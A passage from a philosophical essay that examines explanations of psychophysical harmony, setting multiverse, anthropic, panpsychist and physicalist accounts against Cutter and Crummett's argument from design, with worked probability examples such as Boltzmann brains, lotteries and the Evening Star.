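Many physicists reject theories that imply this, and Carroll (2017) argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that they are right to. Saad distinguishes three complaints in *Lessons from the Void*. The first is that people who accept such a theory should conclude that they are probably Boltzmann brains, and so deceived about nearly everything. The second is that they should then distrust the astronomical observations that led them to the theory. The third is that they should have expected disorderly experiences instead of the orderly ones they have. The comparison with harmony relies on the third complaint, which Saad finds underdeveloped because nobody has said precisely what makes an experience disorderly.

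Saad adds that these complaints depend on assumptions about consciousness. If experience depended on the state of the whole universe, Boltzmann brains might feel nothing, and their numbers would not matter. But he admits that it would be remarkable if the psychophysical laws took a form that solved this problem, so his proposal creates another case of apparent fine-tuning.

Boltzmann brains may also be rarer than critics of the multiverse assume. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematically possible universe exists, and the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga objected that most observers would then have jumbled experiences. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers with figures that he calls extremely made up. Suppose a universe like ours produces one Boltzmann brain every 10⁵⁰⁰ years. The chance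 that one forms in the first 10¹⁰ years is then 1 in 10⁴⁹⁰, so it would take about 10⁵⁰⁰ universes of that age to produce as many Boltzmann brains as there are ordinary observers in a single inhabited universe, which he puts at 10¹⁰. Even if only one universe in 10²²⁹ permits life, ordinary observers are far more common. But this calculation applies only to young universes. Boltzmann brains could keep forming forever after the last stars die, and Alexander treats this as one of many paradoxes about infinity.

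Physicists know why small fluctuations are more common than large ones, but nobody can calculate whether partial harmony is more common than full harmony. If a single principle matches experiences to what brain states represent, a universe where only hearing went wrong would need an exception to that principle, so such universes might be rarer than fully harmonious ones. The comparison with Boltzmann brains is more convincing for feelings, because a law that swaps pleasure and pain seems no more complicated than ours.

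A defender of the multiverse could say instead that whatever produces universes tends to give them harmonious laws. Cutter and Crummett answer that, without God, this tendency would be almost as surprising as harmony in a single universe.

### A more demanding kind of observer

Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, argues that Cutter and Crummett count the wrong beings as observers. He agrees that a mind could have a minimally coherent conscious life without harmony. But he argues that when physicists reason from the existence of observers, they have in mind creatures who can do physics and whose observations are reliable enough to make physics worth doing. He therefore considers only minds that take seriously some scientific or philosophical inquiry into the world around them.

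He calls psychophysical laws harmonious if events around a subject generally produce experiences that represent those events truthfully, and the subject's actions generally follow experiences that help make sense of those actions. Both conditions hold when a woman sees an apple that is really there and then eats it.

His argument begins with the claim that a mind can take inquiry seriously only if it regards its experiences as largely truthful and complete enough to support general conclusions. Someone who believed that most of what she saw was false, or who only ever saw a pink blur, could not rely on any argument based on observation, including one about harmony.

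Next he claims that a mind that takes its experiences to be complete and truthful must also regard its laws as harmonious. Otherwise it would have to think either that its experiences misrepresent events or that they fail to make sense of its actions. If it thought the first, it would give up the assumption that makes inquiry possible. He argues that it could not think the second either, because seeing an apple helps make sense of eating it, and such a mind will assume that it generally sees the apples it eats.

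It follows that any mind engaged in serious inquiry will find that its psychophysical laws appear harmonious. If all possible worlds exist, or enough worlds with different experiences, then some of them contain such minds, and it is no surprise that our laws appear harmonious to us. Gómez-Torrente thinks this protects dualism from the charge that it makes harmony a lucky accident, and gives dualists a reason to believe in the other worlds.

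Restricting the count to inquirers needs a justification, because if people could count whomever they liked, they could explain away any evidence. Someone who saw a message in the stars could count only those who see messages, and then call the message unsurprising. Gómez-Torrente's restriction is better motivated because he argues that inquiry requires apparent harmony instead of defining it that way. But it isn't clear exactly who qualifies. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* lists awkward questions, such as whether an observer has to be thinking about her own existence right now, or whether thinking about an event later tonight is enough.

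The restriction faces a more serious problem in the lukewarm world. Given causal closure, people there publish the same physics papers and the same articles about harmony as we do. If inquiry is something brains and bodies do, these people are inquirers. If judging is also something brains do, they judge that their experiences are rich and truthful, so in that sense their laws appear harmonious to them too. Gómez-Torrente concedes that their beliefs about the world might be mostly true if beliefs are functional states. He must therefore mean conscious inquiry, and must hold that a mind's laws appear harmonious only if its experiences present them that way. Read this way, the restriction is plausible for the lukewarm world, where it is hard to see how anyone could consciously consider a question. It is much less plausible for worlds where only feelings are wrong.

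### Inquirers with the wrong feelings

A chemist who found burns delightful and good meals painful could still see her instruments as they are, and her conscious thoughts, if there are such things, could still follow from one another as ours do. Gómez-Torrente's first premise does not rule out her taking chemistry seriously. His definition of harmony does not count her as an exception either, because it concerns what experiences represent, and her experience of a burn could still represent damage to her hand.

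He left feelings out deliberately. In a footnote he says he is inclined to doubt that any feeling by its own nature gives a reason for bodily behaviour. If he is right, there may be no normative match between pain and avoidance to explain, whether or not other worlds exist. Otherwise, his argument leaves this match unexplained.

Alexander doubts that such a chemist could exist. He thinks inverted feelings would require a total breakdown between the parts of a person that feel, report and decide. He imagines a man who pulls his hand from a fire and says he can't think why, because having it there felt wonderful. But given causal closure, the man would say that it hurt, so the breakdown would never show.

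Constant misery would not necessarily make conscious inquiry impossible. Under closure, a person in agony at every meal has the same brain processes controlling her attention as we do, so she would be too distracted to think about chemistry only if the psychophysical laws made her thoughts wander. In another case, eating when hungry feels neutral instead of pleasant. People there would suffer no more than we do, and it is hard to see why they could not be good chemists.

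So the middle row of the table seems right for feelings. The chance of full harmony is then at most one in six, the same limit as in a single universe, so believing in other universes does not weaken the evidence from pleasure and pain.

### An appearance that could be false

Gómez-Torrente's 2023 argument explains why the laws *appear* harmonious, and he says that it holds whether or not they really are. It therefore leaves actual harmony unexplained. Suppose that the laws gave everybody each experience an hour late. A cook who touched a hot pan at noon would pull her hand away at once, while experiencing whatever her brain had registered at eleven. At one o'clock, as she ate lunch, she would see the pan, feel the burn and feel her arm jerk back. Because all her experiences would be equally late, the laws would appear perfectly harmonious to her, although almost nothing she felt would fit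 what she was doing.

There could be a law like this for every possible delay. Someone who believes in only one universe can dismiss such laws as needless complications. But someone who believes in all possible worlds thinks people really live under these laws and have experiences just like hers, so she needs a reason to think she isn't one of those people. If she concludes she probably is, she loses her evidence that experiences fit behaviour, which was her reason for believing in the other worlds. Saad similarly objects that people who accept a theory that predicts many Boltzmann brains lose their evidence for it.

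Gómez-Torrente replies that physics tolerates only a little philosophical scepticism, and that if we were Boltzmann brains, or otherwise cut off from the world, we would be "pretty much worthless as truth seekers". But the physicists who share this attitude use it to reject theories in which Boltzmann brains predominate, rather than keep those theories and assume that they themselves are lucky exceptions. Carroll argues that the problem comes from brains whose local surroundings are just like an ordinary observer's, and that choosing a different probability distribution over observers can't solve it.

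### Acting at will

In *Consciencia y razonamiento antrópico* (2025), a short Spanish-language paper in the journal *Elenchos*, Gómez-Torrente has since given an argument for real harmony. He says he still hopes to publish a longer, more technical version. Harmony here means that conscious perceptions are reliable and that people's immediate conscious decisions are reliably carried out. For example, if a woman decides to eat the apple in front of her, her hand picks it up.

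He starts from the premise that we have rich and reliable knowledge of the world. Then he considers worlds much like ours whose inhabitants have reliable senses and reason well, but may have little evidence and may be unable to act on their decisions. He limits the worlds to a finite size and a finite number of kinds so that probabilities are well defined. He argues that people who can't move at will are less likely to gain rich knowledge. They can't reliably turn over a stone to see what is underneath or carry out the many steps of an experiment, so their medicine, farming and chemistry would often remain basic.

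Let K be the fact that some creatures have rich knowledge and V the fact that their decisions are reliably carried out. He divides the ways in which their decisions might fail into alternatives D₁, D₂ and so on, each as probable beforehand as V. Then, for every alternative Dᵢ:

if P(K|V) > P(K|Dᵢ), then P(V|K) > P(Dᵢ|K)

This is correct, but he goes on to conclude that creatures with rich knowledge are more likely than not to have their decisions carried out, which doesn't follow. V can be more probable than each alternative and still be much less probable than all of them together. Suppose there are 999 alternatives, V gives creatures a 50 per cent chance of rich knowledge, and each alternative gives them a 1 per cent chance. Given K, V is 50 times as probable as any single alternative, but its probability is only about 5 per cent. It would exceed one half only if each alternative gave creatures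 less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of rich knowledge.

The chance is probably not so low. A passenger on a research ship can learn a great deal about the sea floor even if nobody follows her orders. Similarly, a body could turn over stones and run experiments while its mind wished to lie down. What the mind saw would depend on what the body did, and natural selection can explain why bodies explore. Enactivist philosophers think that perceiving depends essentially on being able to act. Their view would help Gómez-Torrente, but he doesn't rely on it because he doubts that it holds in every possible world.

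This argument might apply indirectly to pleasure and pain. If a burn felt wonderful, the cook would presumably decide to keep her hand on the pan, but her hand would pull away anyway. But the psychophysical laws could also give her a conscious decision to pull away, despite the pleasure. Her movement would then match her decision, and only the pleasure would be mismatched with what she did.

### The price of all possible worlds

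Both versions of the argument need a multiverse in which experiences vary independently of physical events. Gómez-Torrente takes seriously the philosopher David Lewis's modal realism, the view that every possible world exists as fully as ours does. In the Spanish paper he prefers a multiverse of distant finite regions in one spacetime, which by chance contain every combination of physical and conscious properties. Physicists have usually had independent reasons for proposing their multiverses, but he admits that there are probably none for his, so its support has to come from its success in explaining harmony.

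He defends it partly on the historical record. People once explained the regular orbits of the planets and the adaptation of animals by appeal to God or to purposes in nature. In both cases a better explanation involved selection from many outcomes that arose largely by chance. This counts in favour of looking for selection effects. But biologists can dig up the remains of extinct species and astronomers can observe other planets, whereas nobody has observed a world with different psychophysical laws.

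Modal realism also makes it hard to trust experience as a guide to the future. Some possible worlds have been exactly like ours so far but will turn into jelly a second from now, and the people in them have the same evidence we do that tomorrow will be normal. Adelstein raised this objection against Tegmark's multiverse, and the philosophers Peter Forrest and Holly Thomas raised related ones against Lewis in 1982 and 1993.

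Gómez-Torrente (2022) explains in *Modal Realism and Anthropic Reasoning* that Lewis answered Forrest by comparing the sizes of infinite sets. In the simplest kind of world, each point in space and time is either full or empty. There are 2^ℵ₀ such points, as many as there are real numbers, so there are 2^(2^ℵ₀) ways to fill them, a larger infinity called beth-two. If a world's future resembles its past, there are beth-two ways to add undetectable particles to its empty regions without making its inhabitants' predictions any less reliable. There are also beth-two ways to add such particles to a world where predictions fail. So neither kind of world outnumbers the other, and Lewis thought we may keep our ordinary habits of reasoning.

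This answer causes trouble for the explanation of harmony. By the same method, Gómez-Torrente concludes that harmony is neither rare nor typical among all possible worlds, so it looks lucky only if we compare worlds that share our physical history. Among those worlds, he thinks harmonious ones are a tiny minority, even though there may be infinitely many of both kinds. But the standard that makes harmony rare there would also seem to make a normal tomorrow rare among worlds that share our history up to this moment. A modal realist who rejects this standard can keep trusting the past as a guide to the future, but then harmony was not lucky and needs no explanation.

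There is also reason to doubt that infinities of equal size make the odds even. Alexander considers ten records, such as being the tallest or the richest person in one's world. With infinitely many worlds, there are as many record holders as other people. If that gave each of us an even chance of holding each record, the chance of holding none of the ten would be about 1 in 1,000, but almost everyone holds none. He concludes that anyone who believes in infinitely many universes must give some of them more weight than others, and suggests favouring the simpler ones.

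With such weights, worlds that suddenly turn into jelly would count for little, and so might worlds where experience comes an hour late. The buzzing law would presumably count for more than ours, but Gómez-Torrente can ignore it because no conscious inquirers live under it. He still has to count a law that gives people our perceptions but a neutral feeling in place of pleasure, since it seems no more complicated than ours and leaves people just as able to wonder about it.

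## Many minds

Gómez-Torrente's explanation of harmony depends on worlds with different psychophysical laws, which nobody has observed. Saad instead appeals to variety within our own universe. In the 2022 article that describes the treasure hunter, he argues that harmony is evidence for panpsychism, because the fit between our experiences and our behaviour is less surprising if there are a great many other minds that lack such a fit.

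He compares panpsychism with what he calls the biological view, on which nearly all conscious subjects in the physical world are organisms or parts of organisms, such as brains. He leaves out odd intermediate views, such as the view that nearly all conscious subjects are plants. Panpsychism and the biological view concern only where minds are found, so a dualist, a functionalist or a Russellian monist could accept either.

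### The four steps

The argument has four named premises. Harmony is the claim that many types of experience are often followed by actions, or by further experiences, that they give their subject reason for. Urgency is the claim that this fact cries out for explanation. According to Conditional Support, a fact that cries out for explanation supports the views that are better placed to respond to it. According to Advantage, panpsychism is better placed to respond to harmony than the biological view is. It follows that harmony supports panpsychism over the biological view. Saad does not say by how much, and someone who initially thought panpsychism absurd could accept every premise and still think it improbable.

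Cutter and Crummett would accept Harmony and Urgency, since their argument starts from much the same claims. The other two premises are new and open to dispute.

### Explaining a match and making it less striking

Suppose Winslow wins the lottery. Someone who finds this hard to believe may be satisfied to hear that millions of tickets were sold. But the other tickets didn't cause Winslow to win, and he might have won even if his had been the only one. So on some accounts of explanation, the sale of the other tickets does not explain his win. Saad thinks that mentioning them is still a good response, because it makes the win less striking. Panpsychism is meant to make harmony less striking in the same way.

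The alternative is to explain the striking fact outright. Saad sets two conditions for such an explanation. It must not appeal to something that needs explaining about as urgently as the original fact, and its truth must mean that the fact could not easily have failed to hold. Attributing a thousand heads in a row to a fair coin violates the second condition, because the coin could very easily have landed differently. The conditions apply only to striking facts, so a fair coin is a perfectly good explanation of a jumbled sequence of heads and tails.

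Explanations that appeal only to the effects of experiences, or to the psychophysical laws, fail the first condition, because it is just as remarkable that the effects or the laws are so convenient. Saad does not reject these explanations, but compares them to saying that Winslow won because of the way he chose his number and the way the lottery drew the same one. This is correct, but it doesn't make the coincidence any less remarkable. The coincidence is much easier to accept once we learn that many people played.

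### A universe of mostly disorderly minds

Organisms make up a tiny minority of physical things. If rocks, stars or particles also have experiences, we have no evidence from geology or physics that these are harmonious, and supposing that they are would only add more harmony to explain. Saad concludes that panpsychists should think most types of experience are not harmonious. Our harmonious experiences would then be a rare exception, of the kind chance could produce among very many outcomes.

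He suggests in a footnote how the laws might produce this. There could be many fairly simple psychophysical principles, each assigning experiences to a different kind of thing, such as rocks, stars or organisms. If a small but not negligible share of simple principles is harmonious, we should expect at least one kind of thing to have a harmonious principle. For example, if one simple principle in 1,000 is harmonious, the chance that at least one kind has a harmonious principle is about 10 per cent with 100 kinds, 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. He also explains why harmony lasts. A single simple principle covers all organisms at all times, so we have no reason to expect burns to start feeling pleasant tomorrow.

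The chance that harmony arises depends on the number of independent principles, not the number of minds. If a million people all choose the same lottery number, the chance that somebody wins is the same as if one person had chosen it. Likewise, if one principle assigns experiences to everything from electrons to brains, adding more electrons does not give harmony more chances to arise.

This is a problem because most panpsychists do not hold the view in the footnote. According to IAI's *Leibniz provides the blueprint for panpsychism*, no contemporary panpsychist seriously thinks that it feels like anything to be a spoon. They attribute experience to the fundamental entities that make up spoons and people, and hope to derive human experience from the experience of those entities. Saad admits that his version departs from the popular ones, but he doesn't consider this an objection because panpsychists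 have seldom used harmony as evidence in developing their view. Panpsychists who don't follow him seem to face the original puzzle. Cutter and Crummett report that Pautz asks Russellian monists why, of all the possible combinations of underlying qualities, we have the one that makes our experiences harmonious. He calls this winning the "experiential lottery", and it is just as lucky if those qualities are themselves experiences.

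A referee objected that typing monkeys are all the same kind of thing, whereas rocks, stars and people are not. Saad answered that a monkey's sonnet would also be less striking if many different kinds of animals had been typing. This seems right, but a rock is more like an animal that can't press the keys. It does almost nothing, so its experiences have hardly any behaviour to fit, whatever principle covers it. An electron that liked approaching protons, and approached them, would have a very simple harmony. But the harmony that needs explaining matches thousands of experiences with thousands of responses, and the only things we know of with such varied responses are organisms and things organisms have made. A star might still have a rich stream of thoughts that followed sensibly from one another, but unless many inanimate things have inner lives like that, few of the 5,000 kinds had any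 real chance of a harmony like ours.

### Why organisms cannot take the place of rocks

Someone who holds the biological view might make a similar argument. There are many organisms, so perhaps most have disharmonious experiences and the rest are harmonious by luck. If most people who pulled their hands off hot pans felt no pain, it would be less striking that you do.

A drawback of this proposal is that we could no longer know what other people feel. Mørch (2023) explains in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* that each of us has direct access only to our own experiences, and that we infer other people's from their words, actions and faces. She thinks such inferences can make us more than reasonably sure that other people are conscious. But if most people who scream feel a pleasant warmth, or nothing, a scream is no reason to think that somebody is in pain. Saad holds that to avoid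 scepticism about other minds, we must at least attribute experiences to organisms in a way that makes them harmonious. Panpsychists can meet this requirement and still posit disorderly minds in things like rocks, because we don't infer what a rock feels from how it behaves.

The panpsychists' position is harder to defend than it seems, though, because it depends on where the boundaries between principles fall. If mammals and octopuses fall under different principles, then the harmony we find in ourselves is no evidence about octopuses, and an octopus that shrinks from an injury may be feeling pleasure. They therefore have to say that the boundaries lie among inanimate things, not among organisms. "Organism" is a natural category in biology, but it would be surprising to find it in a basic law of nature.

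### Winslow's mistake

Panpsychists who argue from harmony may be committing the inverse gambler's fallacy, the mistake that Hacking and White find in arguments for many universes. Saad illustrates the charge with the example of Winslow, who hears the winning lottery number on the radio. Winslow reasons that somebody has won, that this is more probable if many tickets were sold, and that he therefore has evidence that many were sold.

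In a lottery with a million numbers, the chance that somebody wins is one in a million if Winslow has the only ticket, and about 63 per cent if a million people choose numbers at random. But Winslow knows more specifically that *he* won, and the chance of that is one in a million either way, so his win does not favour either hypothesis about how many people played. The critic argues that, similarly, the existence of a great many minds would make it more probable that some minds are harmonious, but not that ours are.

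The example also counts against Conditional Support. Saad holds both that the sale of many tickets makes Winslow's win less striking and that the win is no evidence that many were sold. So a hypothesis can make a fact less striking without gaining any support from it, and Conditional Support is not true in general. It can be defended only if the case of harmony differs from Winslow's in a relevant way.

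Saad thinks it does. Winslow knows how lotteries work, and so knows that his chance of winning did not depend on how many other people played. We have no such knowledge of how we came to be the minds we are. Saad adds that we always reason from only part of our evidence, and that this is harmless unless the part left out undercuts the part we use. If detectives find Gary's fingerprints at a crime scene, his clean record counts in his favour, but the prints are still evidence against him. They stop being evidence only if it turns out that Glenda planted them. According to Saad, critics have yet to name anything that undercuts the evidence from our harmony in this way.

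The best candidate for further support for the biological view is the fact that the harmonious minds are ours. Saad replies that this adds none, because we already knew we were conscious organisms before we thought about harmony, and because panpsychism and the biological view distribute harmony among organisms in exactly the same way.

This reply proves too much. If the two views agree about how harmony is distributed among organisms, then finding it in organisms gives no further support to panpsychism either. If there is a separate principle for each kind of thing, the chance that the one for organisms is harmonious is one in 1,000, whatever the principles for rocks and stars. We can see this without knowing how we came to be the minds we are, because we know that we are organisms. We can tell this from the inside, whereas Roger, in the case of many universes, could not tell that he lived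 in Universe One.

*Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022), an article on Goff's website Conscience and Consciousness, argues that Jane would be wrong to infer from her fertility doctor's lucky dice roll that many other doctors had also rolled dice. She knows which doctor was hers, just as we know which kind of thing we are.

### Why we are not rocks

Saad could stop assuming that we are organisms and reason as though we might have been any mind. If we were bound to exist wherever a harmonious mind existed, more kinds of mind would make harmony more probable for us. But then it is surprising that we are alive, and Saad co-wrote one of the best statements of this problem. *Panpsychism and Ensemble Explanations* (Li and Saad 2022) discusses the usual explanation of why there is a planet fit for life, which is that there are very many planets. On the biological view, we should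 expect to live on one of the rare hospitable planets, because observers can't live anywhere else. On panpsychism, every planet is full of observers, and almost all of them are on dead planets, which leaves it unexplained why we are on a living one.

A panpsychist might answer that we are *intelligent* observers, and that intelligent observers need a planet with life. Li and Saad agree that this proves we are on such a planet, but they think it explains nothing, because our being intelligent is just as striking. They also doubt that we may count only intelligent observers. Suppose surgeons will perform one of two brain operations on a group of patients. After the first, all of them will wake up as intelligent observers. After the second, all of them will wake up as observers, but only one will be intelligent. If you wake up intelligent, you surely have evidence that the surgeons performed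 the first operation. With 100 patients, your waking up intelligent is 100 times as probable on that hypothesis. But if you counted only intelligent observers, you would have no evidence, since on both hypotheses every intelligent patient wakes up intelligent. The example also makes it harder to accept Gómez-Torrente's decision to count only inquirers. Li and Saad allow that it might still be right to count only intelligent observers when we ask why we are on a planet with life, but they think panpsychists would need to do a lot to show this.

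Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of thing with equal numbers of minds. Harmony has a probability of one in 1,000 on the biological view, so panpsychism can make it at most 1,000 times as probable. But a mind picked at random would be an organism only one time in 5,000 on panpsychism, and nearly every time on the biological view. Together, harmony and our being organisms favour the biological view by about five to one. With fewer kinds, both effects are smaller, but panpsychism's gain from harmony never exceeds its loss from our being organisms. Inanimate things actually vastly outnumber organisms, which makes the loss larger. Some philosophers use another rule, which favours a hypothesis in proportion to how many minds it implies have exactly our evidence. That rule favours neither view, because no rock or star has our evidence.

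A reader who already thinks panpsychism unlikely may have taken part of this loss into account, and she should not count it twice. Saad can fairly say that he concluded only that harmony supports panpsychism, whatever other evidence counts against it. But harmony supports panpsychism only if we assume that we might have been any mind, and the same assumption makes our being organisms evidence against panpsychism.

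Saad's *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* (2024) offers a fallback for people who think the charge of fallacy is probably sound but aren't certain. In its example, one coin decides whether one person or two will each roll a pair of dice. A second coin decides whether you will wake only if the roller assigned to you gets a double six, or if anyone does. You wake up without knowing how either coin landed. Waking is about one and a half times as probable with two rollers as with one, so you have some evidence for two, even though your waking may have depended only on your assigned roller. Similarly, Saad argues, experts have disagreed about the charge for decades, so we should leave room for its being mistaken, and fine-tuning therefore gives us some support for many universes.

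He believes that this defence also works for harmony and panpsychism, but the two cases differ. He relies on the fact that hardly anybody has argued that fine-tuning counts *against* other universes, whereas his article with Li gives a reason to think that the evidence about which minds we are counts against panpsychism. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that the charge is sound, which makes the ratio one, and give 5 per cent to the view that we might have been any mind, which makes it one fifth. The average is 0.96, so uncertainty about the charge doesn't rescue the argument.

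### A designer who left most matter without minds

If panpsychism made our harmony probable without God, it would weaken the argument for a designer even for people who doubt panpsychism. Someone who gave panpsychism a 2 per cent chance on naturalistic atheism could not use a likelihood ratio above 50. If the charge of fallacy is correct, panpsychism sets no such limit, because it leaves our harmony as improbable as before.

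Saad also objects to combining design with the biological view. He grants for the sake of argument that a designer who loved harmony would explain it satisfactorily. But if only organisms have minds, almost all the matter in the universe has no experiences. A harmony-loving designer would more probably have made a world in which most physical things have harmonious experiences, which Saad calls panharmonic panpsychism. So he thinks that harmony still supports panpsychism over the biological view, even for people who first infer a designer from it.

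Cutter and Crummett can begin to answer this objection, because their God values harmony for what it makes possible, such as meaningful agency and rational responses to evidence, rather than for its own sake. An electron that enjoyed approaching protons would be harmonious, but it wouldn't deliberate or learn anything, and it is not obvious that a universe with 10⁸⁰ such electrons is much better than one without them. The objection is stronger if we ask why God did not make more creatures like us. There seems to be room for many more inhabited planets, and an all-powerful God could make such creatures without planets.

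They can also repeat that "divine psychology is hard", and that harmony only has to be much more probable with God than without. This helps less than it may seem, because the scarcity of minds is further evidence with its own likelihood ratio, as suffering is. Suppose that, given harmonious organisms, minds would almost certainly be this rare without God, and there is a 10 per cent chance that God would make them this rare. A ratio of 10,000 for harmony then falls to 1,000, which hardly matters, but a ratio of 50 falls to 5. But nobody knows how rare minds are, since we have examined very few planets closely. Saad says he is setting religious assumptions aside, and a theist who believes in angels or an afterlife will think there are many more minds than a survey of matter would find.

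A theist could also agree with him. Joanna Leidenhag has defended a theological form of panpsychism in a book, and replied to its critics in *Minding Creation* (Leidenhag 2024). If God gave all matter some simple experience, that matter would not be wasted. But Saad points out a risk for theists who go further and claim that particles have harmonious minds. The closer those minds are to ours, the more plausible it becomes that God could have created the two electrons in love from Sinhababu's example without stars, planets or finely adjusted constants. These theists would then have defended one argument for God at the expense of the other.

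## If experiences are physical states

People who explain psychophysical harmony by a designer, a multiverse or panpsychism usually treat experiences and brain states as distinct things that happen to fit together. Many physicalists think an experience simply is a brain state. If so, no law has to connect pain to pulling one's hand away, and nobody had to choose such a law.

### One thing instead of two

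According to the identity theory, experiences are physical states. Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, sets out the theory's attractions, although he rejects it. He uses David Lewis's example of a world containing nothing but black and white pixels. When the pixels form a smiling face, no law is needed to add the face to them. Identity theorists think the same about everything in our world, including pain. For example, pain grows as neurons in certain parts of the cortex fire faster. Dualists need a special law to connect the two. Identity theorists think the faster firing is what people are talking about when they say that the pain is growing, whether they know it or not. So identity theorists need no basic laws except those of physics, which may one day be stated very briefly.

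But the identity does not remove the puzzle on its own. In his article on coincidence, Pautz imagines a critic who finds a suspicious pattern among the identities. Tastes that give people a reason to stop eating are always brain states that make them stop. Reasoning alone does not rule out that the taste of rotten flesh could have been the brain state that makes people eat more.

Pautz's identity theorist answers by also denying that experiences give us reasons by their very nature. It is hard to see how a pattern of firing neurons could do that. So identity theorists will probably combine reliabilism about belief with a behavioural account of what makes tastes and pains bad. There are then no independent facts about reasons for the causes and effects of experiences to match. A philosopher who thinks that pain is a brain state but is bad by its very nature cannot give this answer, and still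 has to explain why that state also makes people pull their hands away from hot pans.

Pautz rejects the identity theory partly because he takes some experiences to be bad by nature, and partly because of an argument about colours. If you start from a shade of red and move away from it in tiny steps of resemblance, you will always arrive at another colour, never at a sound. But a long enough series of small changes could turn the brain pattern that goes with seeing red into the pattern that goes with hearing a note. Pautz concludes that colours cannot be patterns in the brain. An identity theorist could reply that people know only the few qualities their own brains produce, so they cannot say where every possible series of steps would lead. This is a fair reason to doubt the argument, but many self-described physicalist philosophers also find it incredible that the redness they see is just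 neurons firing.

### Laws that could not have been different

Some of these philosophers say instead that brain states ground experiences. On this view a pain and the brain state are distinct, but the brain state makes the pain exist, and could not have failed to. Pautz calls the view emergent physicalism in one article and ground physicalism in the other. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Schaffer, argues in *The Ground Between the Gaps* (2017) that physicalists need not worry that nobody can deduce pain from neurons, because gaps of this kind are everywhere, even between a water molecule and the hydrogen and oxygen atoms that make it up.

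In *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, Schaffer (2020) also builds on Smart's complaint that the dualist's basic laws would have to refer to large-scale patterns in the brain. Physicists now reject versions of quantum mechanics in which a basic law refers to measurement, for much the same reason. The dualist could replace each pattern with a list of every arrangement of particles that would produce it, but the list would be enormous and its entries would have little in common.

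Dualists can reply that even if gaps are everywhere, there is a further gap for consciousness, as Rabin (2019) argues in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*. *Lightweight and Heavyweight* develops another reply, that a water molecule is nothing over and above its atoms, so there is no gap between them.

Whoever is right, the comparison with water does not help explain harmony. Pautz argues this using a theory of colour that he credits to John Campbell, on which the way a tomato's surface reflects light grounds a simple quality, redness. The laws of grounding for colours would be strange but not fortunate, because the redness of a tomato is not in itself a reason to do anything, so no pairing of colours with surfaces is more harmonious than any other. The laws of grounding for pains and tastes do follow a fortunate pattern, and Pautz thinks ground physicalists can only accept it as a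 brute fact. He concludes that we should be less confident in their view.

Grounding gives pain a role in causing behaviour, at least on some theories of causation. If the brain state necessarily comes with pain, then without the pain the cook would not have been in that state, and her hand would not have moved as it did. But if the same state had grounded pleasure, the pleasure would have counted as a cause of the movement in the same way.

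Cutter and Crummett add that ground physicalists have no more reason than dualists to expect harmony. For just about every set of psychophysical laws a dualist can imagine, there is a matching set of grounding laws. Even if only one set is metaphysically possible, no one can work out which one by reasoning alone.

### Which state is pain?

The identity theory might seem to escape this reply, because it has no laws that could vary. Cutter and Crummett concentrate on functionalists, who think pain is a functional state. Suppose it is F, the state that registers damage and causes avoidance. Then pain goes with avoidance. Cutter and Crummett accept this explanation, and they grant for the sake of argument that identities never need explaining. (Chalmers has suggested that harmonious identities might be an exception.) Harmony then seems certain if functionalism is true, so anyone who thinks functionalism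 fairly probable should find harmony unsurprising without God.

They respond with a parody. Dualists think a law links pain with F. If one does, then pain goes with avoidance, so harmony is certain if dualism is true. Nobody would accept this argument, because dualism is only the claim that a law links pain with *some* physical state. People learned by observation that this state is F. Likewise, functionalism is only the claim that pain is some functional state, which might be F, a state that makes people approach, or one that makes them hum.

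If "functionalism" means the claim that pain is F, then functionalism guarantees harmony, but it is much less probable to begin with than the claim that pain is some functional state. Suppose that 10,000 functional states seem equally plausible candidates for pain before anyone looks, and that only F fits the reasons pain gives. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that pain is a functional state should then think there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that it is F.

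Functionalists might object that some candidates are more plausible than others. Pain comes in degrees, for example, so it cannot be a state that is simply on or off. Dualists cannot rule out candidates in this way, because a law could link a pain of constant strength to any physical state. But pleasure comes in degrees too, so the objection does not rule out a world in which pain is the state that makes people go back for more.

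The proposal that pain is that state may seem absurd. If this is because we have spent our lives watching people in pain, then we are relying on the evidence whose probability we are trying to estimate. If it is because of what the word "pain" means, then reasoning alone shows that pain goes with avoidance, and Cutter and Crummett's reply fails. They assume, as they say most physicalists now do, that reasoning alone does not show this.

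Naturalism Next draws on Saul Kripke to question that assumption. Before modern chemistry, people might have thought they could conceive of water turning out to be XYZ, like the liquid on Twin Earth. According to Kripke, they were really conceiving of a different liquid that looked like water. Perhaps people who think they are imagining pain without avoidance are likewise imagining something else. But this matters less than the critics suppose, because however we describe what people had in mind before modern chemistry, they could not tell what water was by thinking about it, and it was sensible to divide their confidence among the possibilities.

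### Boulders and planets

If functionalism is true, even God could not have made pain a different state, just as he could not have made the Evening Star a different planet from the Morning Star. So, given functionalism, harmony is just as improbable if God exists as if he doesn't. A confident functionalist might conclude that harmony gives her no evidence for God.

Cutter and Crummett reply with an example they call Boulder Island. You are about to visit an island covered with heavy boulders. You do not know whether anyone has been there before, and you are fairly confident that people cannot move boulders that heavy. When you arrive, the boulders stand in a neat circle. You should now be confident both that there were earlier visitors and that they could move the boulders. Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony is likewise evidence against functionalism, and that someone who is fairly confident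 of functionalism should conclude from harmony both that God exists and that he could choose which experiences go with which physical states.

This result is surprising because functionalists predicted that pain would go with a functional state, and it does. Cutter and Crummett explain it with a story about ancient astronomers who wonder whether the Evening Star is the same object as one of the many other known bodies. They discover that it has exactly the same size and mass as the Morning Star, which would normally be strong evidence that the two are one. But suppose their religion, which they take somewhat seriously, teaches that a goddess made the Morning Star and a god made the Evening Star to match it. The religion predicts a match with the Morning Star in particular, whereas the hypothesis that the Evening Star is one of the other bodies predicts only that it will match one of them.

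Suppose there are 1,000 other bodies. The astronomers think there is a 90 per cent chance that Hesperus is one of them, with each equally likely, and a 1 per cent chance that the religion is true. Before the discovery, the chance that Hesperus is the Morning Star is therefore 0.09 per cent. After the discovery, the religion is about 11 times as likely to be true as the claim that Hesperus is the Morning Star.

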